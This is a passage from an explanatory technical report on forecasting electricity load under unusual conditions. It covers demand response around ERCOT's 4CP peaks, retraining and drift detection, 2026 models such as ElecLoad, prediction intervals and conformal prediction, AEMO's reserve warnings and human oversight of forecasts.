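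Large flexible users sometimes guess the monthly peak wrong. In June 2024, most believed it had come on Thursday, June 27, and nearly all of those Grid Status examined kept running on Sunday, June 30. The official peak came at 17:45 that Sunday. The calculation leaves out power used to charge batteries, which was above 500 MW on the Thursday but only 63 MW on the Sunday. The final difference between the two days was 230 MW, and a few Bitcoin mines were big enough to have moved the peak to another day on their own.

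To forecast these users' demand, ERCOT therefore has to predict when they will expect a peak, which may not be when one occurs. In the method Butler describes, ERCOT combines this year's loads, its seven-day forecast and last year's loads scaled up for growth, then finds the 11 days with the highest load in a period of about a month. If an upcoming day is among them, ERCOT forecasts that these users will cut their demand by a large amount, as they did on past days when they responded strongly.

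Publishing a forecast can change load enough to make the forecast wrong. Suppose load will reach 84,000 MW if nobody responds, and large users cut 2,500 MW whenever the forecast is above 83,000 MW. No published forecast would then be right. Any forecast above 83,000 MW triggers the cut and load reaches only 81,500 MW, so a forecast of 84,000 MW would be 3.1% too high. Any lower forecast triggers no cut and load reaches 84,000 MW, so a forecast of 81,500 MW would be 3.0% too low.

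A gradual response does allow a correct forecast. If users cut 500 MW for every 1,000 MW by which the forecast, f, exceeds 80,000 MW, then:

f = 84,000 − 0.5 × (f − 80,000)

f ≈ 82,667 MW

Real users also rely on their own forecasts, so the operator's forecast influences them less than in these examples. But in the abrupt case, retraining could leave the operator short of generation. A model retrained on the 81,500 MW day would forecast a lower load the next time, and the users might not respond. The operator can avoid this by forecasting the load without any response, then subtracting a separate forecast of the response.

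Operators also change load directly. ERCOT slides published by ESIG (2026) list customers whose consumption ERCOT's dispatch software controls and others with contracts to cut theirs in an emergency. If an operator cuts 3,000 MW on the hottest day and trains on the metered load, the model learns that extreme heat brings less demand. Developers have to add back the amount actually cut, which during Winter Storm Elliott was far smaller than PJM had expected.

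Texas law requires the state's utility commission to review the 4CP method and amend its rules on transmission charges by December 31, 2026. If large users lose their reason to avoid summer peaks, a model trained on data from under the old rules will predict cuts in demand that no longer happen.

### Retraining and online updating

A model retrained on all past data with equal weight adapts slowly to an abrupt change. Suppose a lockdown lowers load by 10% and an operator retrains the model every night on three years of data. After 10 days, lockdown days make up 0.9% of the data. If no input identifies those days, the model would lower its forecast by only about 0.1%.

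Giving recent days more weight speeds this up. If a day's weight halves every 30 days, 10 days of lockdown have about 21% of the total weight, and 30 days have half. The forecast would fall by about 2% after 10 days and 5% after 30 days.

Online updating adjusts the model after each new measurement instead of training it again. Obst and colleagues used a Kalman filter, which multiplies each curve in the GAM by an adjustable factor. Every day, the filter makes a forecast, measures the error and moves the factors by a fraction of it. For a single factor that sets the overall level of load, the update is:

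new level = old level + K × (actual load − forecast load)

K = P / (P + σ²)

P measures how uncertain the level is, σ² is the variance of random errors, and K is the fraction of the last forecast error used to correct the next forecast. If P is one-ninth of σ², K is 0.1, and a load 6,000 MW below the forecast lowers the next forecast by 600 MW. If P is nine times σ², K is 0.9 and the next forecast falls by 5,400 MW. The higher K suits a lockdown, but after an unusually quiet Monday it would make Tuesday's forecast far too low.

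To solve this, the researchers raised P sharply on the day the lockdown began, a step they call a break. They tried three other methods: fine-tuning the GAM on lockdown data, applying the changes seen in Italy (where lockdown started a week earlier), and combining 12 forecasts with weights based on recent accuracy. The table gives the MAPE of each method.

| Method | Before lockdown | First month | Next seven weeks |
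|---|---|---|---|
| GAM with no adaptation | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| More weight on recent data | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with a break | | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning | | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Changes borrowed from Italy | | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Combination of 12 forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

Even the best method had twice its usual error in the first month, and its error came close to normal only in the second period. The Italian data helped most at the start. On the first two days, the version that used it had an RMSE of 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the unadapted GAM. It became less accurate than the unadapted GAM once Italy's load recovered faster than France's.

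One of the 12 forecasts treated every day as a Saturday. It had the highest error in the first month, 6.09%, but leaving it out raised the combination's error from 2.54% to 3.01%. It forecast too little load and the others too much, so their errors partly canceled. The researchers added it after seeing that weekdays had come to resemble Saturdays, and they used observed temperatures. An operator working in real time would therefore probably have done somewhat worse.

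*Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) reported less benefit from updating. Fine-tuning on lockdown data hardly improved its models, and a random forest had an error of 8.20% before and after, possibly because a few new weeks had little influence among years of old data. Adding data on how much people moved around reduced errors by 25% to 40%. Chen and colleagues also used mobility data, from Apple and Google, and trained one network on several regions because each had only a few months of lockdown records. When the cause of a change is measurable, adding it as an input can work better than retraining, but operators did not have mobility data ready in March 2020.

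Online updating carries an extra risk for an LSTM because the same weights handle all conditions. If training continues through a mild spring, the network can lose some of its response to cold, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), which is about forecasting demand for cloud computing, lists three types of remedy: mixing old examples into the new training data, limiting how much the weights can change, and adding new parts to the network. Its own method is designed only to stay accurate in current conditions, which would be a poor goal for a grid operator because severe cold comes back.

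### Detecting drift

Drift detectors monitor a model's errors and signal when they have grown too much to be chance. The Page–Hinkley test adds up how far each error exceeds its usual level:

mₜ = Σ (eᵢ − ē − δ)

Here eᵢ is the error on day i, ē is the usual average error and δ is a small tolerance. The detector raises an alarm when m has risen by more than a threshold above its lowest value so far. If the usual error is 1.5%, the tolerance is 0.5% and the threshold is 6, a daily error of 4.83% (the French average in the first month) adds 2.83 to m each day and triggers the alarm on the third day. That is early enough to be useful in an eight-week lockdown.

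The alarm comes too late in a cold snap. With the same settings, PJM's peak error of 6.6% on December 23, 2022 would have added 4.6 to the running total, and the 7.2% error on December 24 another 5.2, so the alarm would have come after the second peak. A lower threshold would have caught the first error but would also raise an alarm on many ordinary bad days.

Other detectors compare two periods. The one in AdaptLSTM compares average errors in two windows and sets its threshold from validation data. *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection* (2025) searches for dates when a series changed and retrains the model only if it finds one. Its test data include records of electricity use and of heating and cooling. The result can depend heavily on the periods chosen. January always looks like a change when compared with October, but may not when compared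 with the previous January. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that drift detection is an ill-posed problem.

Texas already uses a basic version. ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview August 2025* (2025) plots each month's average day-ahead error in net load against a goal of 4,000 MW. Net-load error also includes errors in wind and solar forecasts, so better wind forecasts could hide a growing error in demand forecasts.

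### Three designs from 2026

Three designs published in 2026 aim to forecast load in unusual conditions without waiting for weeks of new data. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaCNP, which gives more weight to past days that resemble the day to be forecast. Abubakkar and colleagues penalize their ensemble during training for physically implausible forecasts. *ElecLoad* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read weather alerts and other notices.

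| | AdaCNP | Physics-informed ensemble | ElecLoad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Next 24 hours | Next hour | Next 24 or 96 hours |
| Test data | PJM, and a utility's records from 1985 to 1992 | ERCOT, 2024 and 2025 | Eight sources, including PJM, SPP and ERCOT |
| Extreme cases | Number of days not stated | 142 hours | No separate extreme set; 32 PJM and 8 SPP cases with several real events |
| How the researchers chose them | Load curve unlike those of nearby days | Load far from the month's median | Notices in effect during the forecast period |
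| Weather inputs | Forecast temperatures for PJM | Station observations | Forecasts for one source, unclear for the rest |

None of the three studies compares its model with a grid operator's own forecast.

### AdaCNP: weighting similar days

AdaCNP builds on the conditional neural process, a network that turns each past example into a list of numbers, averages the lists and uses the average to make a forecast. On a day of extreme cold, a few relevant examples can get lost among hundreds of mild ones. AdaCNP therefore scores each example's similarity to the new day, sᵢ, and converts the scores into weights:

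wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

If three past days have scores of 2, 0 and 0 and τ is 1, the most similar day gets 79% of the weight, compared with 33% in a plain average. If τ is 0.5, it gets 96%. The network then produces an average and a variance for each of the next 24 hours. It doesn't need retraining for a new event because it can use different examples.

Hu and colleagues identified extreme days by comparing each day's load curve with those of the seven days before and after. A day counted as extreme if its average difference was more than three standard deviations above the norm. This rule would pick out a holiday or a one-day cold snap but could miss most of a two-week heat wave, because the neighboring days would be just as hot.

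The abstract reports a 22% reduction in mean squared error relative to the strongest baseline. The results table shows much smaller gains over the plain conditional neural process. The error falls from 0.99 to 0.95 on PJM's load (about 4%) and from 0.11 to 0.10 on the older utility's (about 9%, or at most about 17% allowing for rounding). The stated uncertainty on PJM's figures is around 0.1, more than twice the difference between them.

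All four baselines were other neural processes or a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also forecasts from similar examples. The Gaussian process was a weak baseline, with about 80 times AdaCNP's error on PJM's load. The test provides weak evidence that weighting by similarity beats a plain average, and no evidence that AdaCNP beats an LSTM or a regression on temperature. AdaCNP also needs a similar past day to draw on, and MISO had none before Elliott.

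### Physics-informed penalties

Abubakkar and colleagues combine two networks. One is a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in the last 24 hours, and the other is a transformer. The final forecast gives them weights of 38% and 62%, chosen on data from 2023. Both networks train on this loss:

L = mean squared error + 0.1 × curve penalty + 0.05 × ramp penalty

The curve penalty applies when a forecast falls outside a band around ERCOT's normal load at that temperature. The researchers model this load with two parabolas that meet at 18.5°C and give about 71,600 MW at −10°C and 84,800 MW at 40°C. The ramp penalty applies when the forecast changes by more than about 4,800 MW from one hour to the next.

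The researchers flagged an hour as extreme if its load differed from the surrounding month's median by more than three times the typical deviation. They call the 142 flagged hours "events", but one storm can produce many such hours. The paper names only three weather events in the test period: a cold outbreak in January 2024, a summer heat dome and a cold snap that December.

| Model | MAPE, all hours | MAPE, flagged hours |
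|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network alone | 1.72% | 3.48% |
| Transformer alone | 1.28% | 2.61% |
| Ensemble | 1.18% | 2.07% |

Over all hours, the ensemble leads the transformer by 0.10 percentage points, which is within the variation of up to 0.12 points between repeated training runs of the same model. Its lead is larger in the flagged hours. Removing both penalties raised the RMSE in those hours from 1,587 to 1,861 MW, which is reasonable evidence that the penalties helped in this test. During the December cold snap, the version without penalties briefly overestimated load by about 3,100 MW.

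In an hour-ahead test, the latest load already reflects most of the cold, so the result does not show whether the penalties would help a day ahead. The training data also include Winter Storm Uri, so extreme cold was not new to the model. Unless the researchers corrected for load shedding, the recorded loads from that storm understate demand.

The penalties could also do harm when the relation between temperature and load changes. ERCOT's load grew by about 1.7% a year in these data, so after four years the same temperature would bring about 7% more load. Unless someone updates the curve, the penalty would pull forecasts down. The ramp limit has a similar weakness, since load changed by more than the limit in one hour in 200 in the training data. A sudden cold front, or a large group of miners switching back on after a peak, might well exceed it too.

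### ElecLoad: reading notices of events

ElecLoad can respond to an event before it affects the load, because it reads the announcement. It uses a language model with 4 billion parameters and works in four steps:

1. The main agent reads the past load, other data such as temperature, and any notices. It estimates when each event will affect load and whether the effects will add up or offset each other.
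2. It forecasts the whole period at once or divides it into up to four segments, which copies of the same model forecast separately.
3. It checks the segments against its analysis and can send up to two back for revision.
4. It adjusts the values where segments meet, if necessary.

For example, a heat wave might raise load all afternoon while a demand-response program lowers it from 17:00 to 20:00. The agent could treat those three hours as one segment and the period afterward, when customers catch up on delayed consumption, as another.

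Zhang and colleagues compared ElecLoad with 14 other methods on 11 combinations of data and forecast length, using two error measures for each. ElecLoad came first in 13 of the 22 comparisons and second in six. The table shows ElecLoad's day-ahead errors as a percentage of total load, next to those of two pretrained models that do not read notices.

| Load | ElecLoad | TimesFM-3 | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
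| PJM | 3.13% | 3.43% | 3.61% |
| SPP | 2.36% | 2.66% | 2.64% |
| National loads in the Nord dataset | 3.52% | 3.29% | 3.60% |
| ERCOT, not in ElecLoad's training data | 4.33% | 3.99% | 4.28% |

ElecLoad was trained on earlier years of data from PJM and SPP, while the two pretrained models had no such training for this task. Both pretrained models outperformed ElecLoad on ERCOT, where it had no local training either. Part of ElecLoad's lead on PJM and SPP may therefore come from its training on those grids rather than from an ability to account for events.

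ElecLoad's largest gain was on data from a 2014 forecasting competition, where its error was 18% lower than that of the next best method. In 170 of the 200 test cases in this data, the researchers had added invented events that changed the load by formula. Demand response, for example, was simulated by lowering the load by around 20% and adding half of the reduction back later. ElecLoad had trained on events built with the same formulas. This shows that a language model can learn to apply a described effect, but real customers' responses to such events do not follow a formula.

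Few cases included real events. In the 32 PJM cases with more than one event, forecasting in adaptive segments had an error of 3.69%, versus 4.31% when the same model forecast the whole day at once. In the eight SPP cases, the errors were 3.11% and 3.43%. A storm lasting several days could supply more than one case, so there may be even fewer separate storms. The researchers chose forecast periods to cover different seasons and numbers of notices, not to test record weather.

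In PJM cases where every notice was irrelevant to the load, removing the text from ElecLoad raised its error from 3.26% to 3.83%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ElecLoad gains by understanding events, because removing irrelevant text should have made little difference. In cases with no notices at all, the version without text had a lower error, at 2.41% against 2.63%.

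## Forecasts that state their own uncertainty

Adapting a model to new conditions reduces its errors but cannot remove them, so an operator must also judge how large tomorrow's error might be. A probabilistic forecast gives a range of possible loads instead of a single number. A reliable range is narrow before an ordinary Tuesday and wide before a cold front, so the operator can adjust reserve to match.

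### Quantiles, intervals and scenarios

A quantile forecast gives a load level and the probability that actual load will stay below it. If the 95% quantile for 18:00 is 136,000 MW, load at that hour should have about a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding 136,000 MW. A prediction interval is the range between two quantiles. The range from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile is a 90% interval. Load should fall below this interval 5% of the time and above it 5% of the time, but only the misses above it can leave an operator short of power.

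Hourly quantiles do not show how errors in different hours are related. Load would exceed its 95% quantile in at least one hour on 71% of days if the errors were independent, but on only 5% of days if all 24 errors always moved together. To size reserve for a whole day, an operator needs scenarios, which are possible load curves for the full day.

Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, compared several ways of turning the same day-ahead quantiles into 200 scenarios for a cluster of 448 AI chips at MIT. Drawing each hour independently gave jagged curves with exaggerated peaks. The resulting reserve of 9.43 kW was larger than necessary, falling short in 3.3% of forecasts against a target of 10%. Rearranging the draws to follow the pattern of past errors cut the reserve to 7.59 kW, with a shortfall in 7.6% of forecasts, and lowered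 the average cost by 10.6%.

### Training an LSTM with the pinball loss

A network trained on squared error learns to forecast the average load. To learn a quantile instead, it needs the pinball loss, which penalizes errors in the two directions differently. For a quantile level τ, a forecast q and an actual load y:

loss = τ × (y − q) if y is at or above q

loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

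Suppose the forecast for the 90% quantile is 105,000 MW. A load of 108,000 MW gives a loss of 0.9 × 3,000 = 2,700, while a load of 102,000 MW gives a loss of only 0.1 × 3,000 = 300. During training, each load above the forecast raises it with a weight of 0.9, and each load below lowers it with a weight of 0.1. These adjustments balance when nine loads fall below the forecast for each one above it.

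To check this, take ten equally likely loads of 101,000, 102,000 and so on up to 110,000 MW:

| Forecast of the 90% quantile | Average pinball loss |
|---|---|
| 105,500 MW | 1,250 |
| 109,000 MW | 450 |
| 112,000 MW | 650 |

To forecast quantiles, an LSTM needs only a larger readout, and its gates and states can stay the same. For nine quantiles in each of 24 hours, the readout has 216 outputs, and training minimizes the average pinball loss over all of them. Yao and colleagues trained a convolutional network this way. The loss doesn't force the quantiles to stay in order, so the 90% quantile can come out below the 75% quantile, and developers often sort the outputs afterwards. With a linear readout, the upper quantiles have a highest possible value, as a single forecast does.

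### Coverage and sharpness

Coverage is the share of actual loads that fall inside the forecast interval, and sharpness is how narrow that interval is. *A Behavior-Guided Online Probabilistic Forecasting Method for Electric vehicle Charging Loads* (2026) measures sharpness as the average interval width divided by the range of observed loads.

A forecast can easily do well on coverage or sharpness alone. An interval from 0 to 300,000 MW would always contain PJM's load, and an interval 10 MW wide would be very sharp. Even a forecast with exactly 90% coverage can be useless. An operator could issue the middle 90% of last year's hourly loads as the interval for every hour of this year. Coverage would be about 90% if the years were similar, but the interval would be the same at 04:00 in April as at 18:00 in a heat wave. Comparing widths therefore makes sense only between forecasts with similar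 coverage.

Interval scores combine the width of a forecast interval with a penalty when the load falls outside it. One common version for a 90% interval adds 20 MW to the width for every megawatt by which the load misses the interval.

### Conformal prediction

Pinball loss does not guarantee the right coverage on new data. Conformal prediction corrects the intervals using errors the model made on data kept out of training. The basic version has four steps:

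1. Train the model on one part of the record and keep another part for calibration.
2. Forecast the calibration period and calculate the size of each of the n errors.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted share of misses.
4. Add that error to each new forecast, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

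With 99 errors and a 90% target, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 3,200 MW, the interval around a forecast of 120,000 MW runs from 116,800 to 123,200 MW.

The method assumes that past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds for any model, though a poor one gets wide intervals. The 90% is an average over many cases and is not guaranteed for cold days in particular.

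Basic conformal prediction gives every hour's interval the same width. Conformalized quantile regression starts from a model's predicted quantiles, so its intervals can still widen on uncertain days, and adjusts them according to how far the load fell outside them.

If there are too few calibration errors for the target coverage, the only valid interval is infinitely wide, as Manokhin (2026) notes in *pyconformal*. A 90% interval needs at least nine errors, and a 99.9% interval needs at least 999, or almost three years of daily peaks. With exactly 999, the half-width of the 99.9% interval is the largest error. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead estimates the tail of the error distribution statistically. In its tests, which did not use load data, this gave better coverage than the ordinary method for targets above 95%.

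### Adaptive versions for time series

Load forecast errors are not exchangeable. They come in runs during storms and holidays, and errors from a mild autumn are a poor guide to January. Adaptive conformal inference responds by changing the miss rate it aims for after each result:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − missₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, missₜ is 1 if the load fell outside the latest interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and γ of 0.02, a miss lowers the rate used to set the next interval from 10% to 8.2%, which widens that interval. A load inside the interval raises the rate by 0.2 percentage points. The long-run miss rate therefore stays near 10% even if conditions change.

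After six misses in a row, the rate in this example would fall below zero, and the interval would become infinite. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) tested the adaptive method on real demand data from New South Wales. The intervals contained 90% to 91% of the demand values, but their average width was infinite with all three forecasting models. Limiting the rate can break the method's guarantee. Manokhin found two software packages that limited the rate, and their miss rates reached 14% and 33% against a target of 10%.

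Coverage also does not show whether the misses occur in a row. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compared six methods on the same state's half-hourly demand. Two had coverage of about 93%, but the longest run of misses was three half-hours for one and seven for the other. An operator would have more trouble with the second, because reserve used in the first half-hour may still be in use in the seventh.

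Prediction intervals adapt slowly during a short storm. A day-ahead interval can use only errors the operator already knows. If PJM had used the rule above once a day during Winter Storm Elliott, missing the first peak would have raised the target coverage for the second only from 90% to 91.8%.

### A 95% interval that misses every storm

Suppose a 95% interval contains the peak load on all 95 ordinary days in a test but on none of the five storm days. Its coverage is exactly 95%, but the operator would have been misled on the five days when the interval mattered most. MISO's risk predictions in fall 2025 had a similar flaw.

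If a 90% interval covers only 67% of loads in the daily peak hour but 91% in the other 23 hours, its overall coverage is still 90%. A useful test therefore reports coverage separately for cold days, hot days, holidays and peak hours.

Researchers need to define these groups using information available before the load occurs, such as a forecast temperature below 10°F. If they instead pick days with unusually high load, even a perfect interval will look bad, because days when load rose above it are more likely to be in the group.

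The most important groups contain few days. In the example, five misses out of five are strong evidence of failure, because an interval with true coverage of 95% would miss all five only about three times in ten million. Five hits out of five, however, would be weak evidence that the interval is reliable. The table gives the lowest true coverage that would still produce a perfect result at least 5% of the time.

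| Storm days tested, all inside the interval | Lowest plausible coverage |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

At five storm days a year, collecting 59 storm days would take about 12 years. The calculation also treats the days as independent, although one storm can last several days. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026), a study of power outages, reported coverage by weather type but left out ice storms because its test set had only 18.

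Calibrating storm days separately is limited by the same shortage of data. Conformal prediction needs forecast errors from at least 19 past storm days to give a finite 95% interval. With five, it can support at most an 83% interval.

Even a full year of hourly data contains less information than it seems to. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) put 90% intervals of about ±549 MW around corrected day-ahead forecasts for New England, using one year for calibration and another for testing. For exchangeable errors, it gives this standard error for the coverage:

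√[α(1 − α)(1/n + 1/m)]

With 8,760 hours in both the calibration set (n) and the test set (m), the standard error is 0.45 percentage points, so coverage below 89% would look like a fault. If the errors within each day were so closely correlated that each day counted as one observation, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and coverage of 86% could be due to chance.

### Uncertain weather and an uncertain load model

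Uncertainty in a load forecast comes from both the weather forecast and the load model. Weather centers estimate the weather part by running their model many times from slightly different starting conditions, which produces a set of forecasts called an ensemble. Passing each forecast through the load model gives a set of load scenarios. Each scenario follows one simulated course of the weather, so it preserves the correlation between hours that the weather causes.

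Suppose the ensemble's temperatures have a standard deviation of 2°F and the load model's own errors have one of 2,000 MW. If the two are independent, PJM's rates of 2,600 MW per degree on hot days and 400 MW per degree at the least sensitive temperatures give:

| Day | Spread from weather | Combined spread | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 5,200 MW | 5,570 MW | ±9,160 MW |
| Mild | 800 MW | 2,150 MW | ±3,540 MW |

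A weather ensemble cannot reveal a fault in the load model. During Winter Storm Elliott, some operators' models were wrong even when given the actual weather. Running an ensemble through those models would have produced a range of loads, but the whole range could have been too low.

Researchers also divide uncertainty into aleatoric, which comes from random variation that more training data would not remove, and epistemic, which comes from the limits of the model and its training data. One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to run a network many times with random parts switched off and see how much the forecasts differ. They should differ more in weather unlike that in the training data. However, agreement between the runs does not prove that the forecast is right, because they could all level off in the same way at high loads and forecast too low.

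### From the 2014 competition to recent tests

The load track of the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014 made quantile forecasts and the pinball loss much more familiar in the field. Teams forecast a U.S. utility's hourly load about a month ahead, submitting 99 quantiles for each hour, and the organizers ranked the entries by pinball loss. The winning team, from the French electricity company EDF, forecast a distribution of temperatures and then used it to forecast load. Quantile regression forests and gradient boosting also did well, according to *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids*.

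The competition is weak evidence about day-ahead intervals because it tested forecasts made a month ahead, when nobody has a useful forecast of each day's weather. It also ranked teams by an average score, so a team could win without good coverage on cold days.

Recent tests more often report coverage. All the intervals below had a target of 90% and were for forecasts up to 24 hours ahead.

| Load | Method | Coverage |
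|---|---|---|
| PJM | Bayesian transformer | 90.4% overall, 89.6% in heat waves, 90.1% in cold snaps |
| PJM | Ordinary LSTM | 64.7% in heat waves, 67.2% in cold snaps |
| Victoria, Australia | Conformal, default software settings | 64.7% |
| Victoria, Australia | Conformal, same software with 10 calibration periods | 82.4% |
| Victoria, Australia | Conformal, all errors known so far | 90.8% |
| AI computing cluster | Gradient boosting | 63.4% |
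| AI computing cluster | Gradient boosting with online correction | 87.3% |

Manokhin's three results for Victoria use the same point forecasts. By default, the software calculated each interval from only two past errors for each hour ahead, too few for any valid 90% interval. With 10 errors, it should have used the largest, but it used a value just above the second largest. The intervals that reached 90.8% coverage had a median width 2.4 times that of the default ones, so anyone comparing sharpness alone would have chosen the default.

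Use of the AI cluster had risen in mid-May, about 61% of the way through the training period. The gradient boosting model had learned how large errors were when the cluster was less busy, so its intervals were too narrow. Yao and colleagues corrected each quantile using errors from the previous 14 days in similar operating conditions. For their convolutional network, which already had coverage of 87.6%, the correction widened the intervals from 10.9 to 12.6 kW but barely changed coverage. A load this small, averaging 31 kW, is far less predictable than a regional grid's.

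The PJM results are the most directly relevant to storms, but they need careful interpretation. The LSTM in that comparison produces single-value forecasts, so its intervals must have come from an added assumption about its errors. Its poor coverage therefore doesn't show that an LSTM trained with the pinball loss would perform poorly. The transformer's inputs cover the past week and include no forecast of the next day's weather, so its 90.1% coverage in cold snaps is surprising. Its intervals were 4,960 MW wide on average. PJM's own forecast for December 23, 2022 was about 9,000 MW too low, so an interval centered on that forecast would have needed to be more than 18,000 MW wide to contain the load.

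Hu and colleagues tested AdaCNP's probabilistic forecasts on extreme days. Its pinball loss on PJM's load was 1.3% lower than the next best model's, but they did not report coverage, so the result does not show whether the intervals were wide enough.

Operators that forecast net load also need reliable intervals for wind and solar power. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) found that existing 90% intervals for renewable output in ERCOT covered 77.5% of outcomes for the whole system and 47.9% at individual sites. Conformal methods brought coverage close to 90%.

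### Australia's Forecast Uncertainty Measure

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) has used machine learning since 2018 to estimate forecast uncertainty, which helps determine when it must warn that reserves are too low. The rule for these warnings, the Australian Energy Market Commission's *Declaration of Lack of Reserve Conditions*, applies when the probability of involuntary load shedding is "more than remote".

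AEMO first forecasts each region's excess supply, which is available generation plus possible imports minus demand. The Forecast Uncertainty Measure is the 95% quantile of the error in that forecast, in the direction of too little supply. It covers the next 72 hours. Because the error includes plant failures and renewable output as well as demand, the measure reflects any tendency for them to go wrong together. AEMO's *Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) set three levels of warning:

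| Level | AEMO declares it when forecast reserves are |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below the measure or the combined size of the two largest likely failures, whichever is larger |
| 2 | Below the measure or the size of the largest likely failure, whichever is larger |
| 3 | Zero or less |

Suppose a region expects 1,500 MW of reserves tomorrow evening. Its largest likely failure would remove 700 MW of supply, and the two largest together would remove 1,350 MW. On a calm day with an uncertainty measure of 600 MW, AEMO would issue no warning. If heat and uncertain solar output raised the measure to 1,600 MW, the same reserves would trigger a level 2 warning.

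Since June 2024, a quantile regression model has calculated the measure from forecast temperature, sunshine and renewable output, the current error in the demand forecast, the mix of coal, gas and hydroelectric generation, and the date and time. AEMO retrains the model every quarter, typically on five years of data.

AEMO also limits the measure to guard against faults in its systems. In New South Wales, it cannot exceed about 2,120 MW for a period 24 hours ahead. For periods up to 18 hours ahead, it can rise by no more than 19 MW from one run to the next, so a rise of 600 MW would take 32 runs. These limits would stop a software error from triggering a false warning, but they could also delay a justified increase before a storm.

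Evidence on how well the measure works is limited. AEMO's *NEM Lack of Reserve Framework Quarterly Reports* run from early 2018 to June 2026, and an internal review in August 2023 found no material issues with how AEMO interpreted or applied the guidelines, though this finding concerns procedure rather than accuracy. A direct test would count how often the actual error exceeded the measure, which should be about 5% of the time, and repeat the count for hot evenings alone. AEMO's *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) describes the new model's output as slightly better, but AEMO's main reason for the change was to stop depending on an outside company's software.

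Shell Energy and two industry associations asked AEMO to lower the confidence level from 95% to 50%. They argued that 95% causes too many false warnings, which can lead AEMO to activate emergency reserves unnecessarily. AEMO kept 95% and postponed the question to a later review. At 50%, the measure would be close to zero whenever forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low. Forecast uncertainty would then hardly affect the warnings, which would depend almost entirely on the size of the largest likely failures.

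## Operator oversight, software failures and legal duties

Forecasters and dispatchers can change a load forecast before anyone uses it to schedule power plants. In a 2024 white paper on AI, NERC describes forecasting as partly an art and holds that the operator should have the final say. PJM takes a similar view. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) write in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* that the control room still needs human judgment because the grid can get into situations that were not in the models' training data. But human review protects the grid only if the reviewer can tell that a forecast is wrong and has a better one to replace it.

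### How people adjust a forecast

Operators that blend several models can change how much weight each one gets. Suppose three models forecast tomorrow's peak at 128,000, 131,000 and 137,000 MW, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%:

0.5 × 128,000 + 0.3 × 131,000 + 0.2 × 137,000 = 130,700 MW

If the forecaster thinks the third model is most accurate in cold weather and swaps the first and last weights, the blend rises to 133,400 MW. No choice of weights can raise the blend above 137,000 MW, the highest of the three forecasts. If all three forecasts are too low, the forecaster has to add megawatts by hand.

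Forecasters also look for past days with similar weather. Suppose the closest match for a very cold Saturday is a Tuesday three years ago, when load peaked at 125,000 MW. If load has grown by 4% since then, the same weather would now produce a peak of 130,000 MW on a Tuesday. If Saturdays usually run 5% lower, the estimate falls to 123,500 MW. But that 5% is based on ordinary Saturdays, and the gap may be smaller when most of the extra load is heating.

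The simplest adjustment is to raise the whole forecast before a storm. PJM's staff did this for the first peak of Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022 but lowered the forecast for the second peak by almost as much. Both forecasts were too low, so the adjustments barely changed the total error over the two days.

A forecaster can also choose a more cautious version of an existing forecast. During the same storm, ERCOT's meteorologists thought the usual wind and solar forecasts might be too high, according to ERCOT (2023). A special forecast that allowed for icing was only slightly lower, so they switched to a forecast that output should exceed about 80% of the time. The cautious forecast was too low for wind, but the usual one would have been slightly too high at the evening peak on December 22. The day-ahead wind error averaged 5.07% during the storm, compared with 3.6% for the month. The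 cautious choice might therefore look like a mistake if it were judged only by average error.

### Whether adjustments help

Some of the best evidence on human adjustments to forecasts comes from product sales. Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues studied more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often made it worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, a difference the researchers linked to optimism.

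The finding about size may also apply to load, since a forecaster who makes a large change usually has a specific reason, such as an approaching cold front. The finding about direction may not, because load forecasters have no sales targets to be optimistic about. But they do have a reason to forecast high, since a shortage is worse than a surplus.

People can also trust a forecast too much. In *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, warns that with less human oversight, staff may understand less about how AI-driven results affect operations. The group also cites the World Economic Forum's concern about over-reliance on technology in financial markets.

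Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested over-reliance on automation with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than those without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

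The participants were students, and professional dispatchers may be more skeptical. Dispatchers also see the actual load within minutes, so they get regular feedback. But a day-ahead forecast that is 5% too low can look normal until load starts to rise above it, and by then it may be too late to start slower plants.

### ERCOT's December 2022 upgrade

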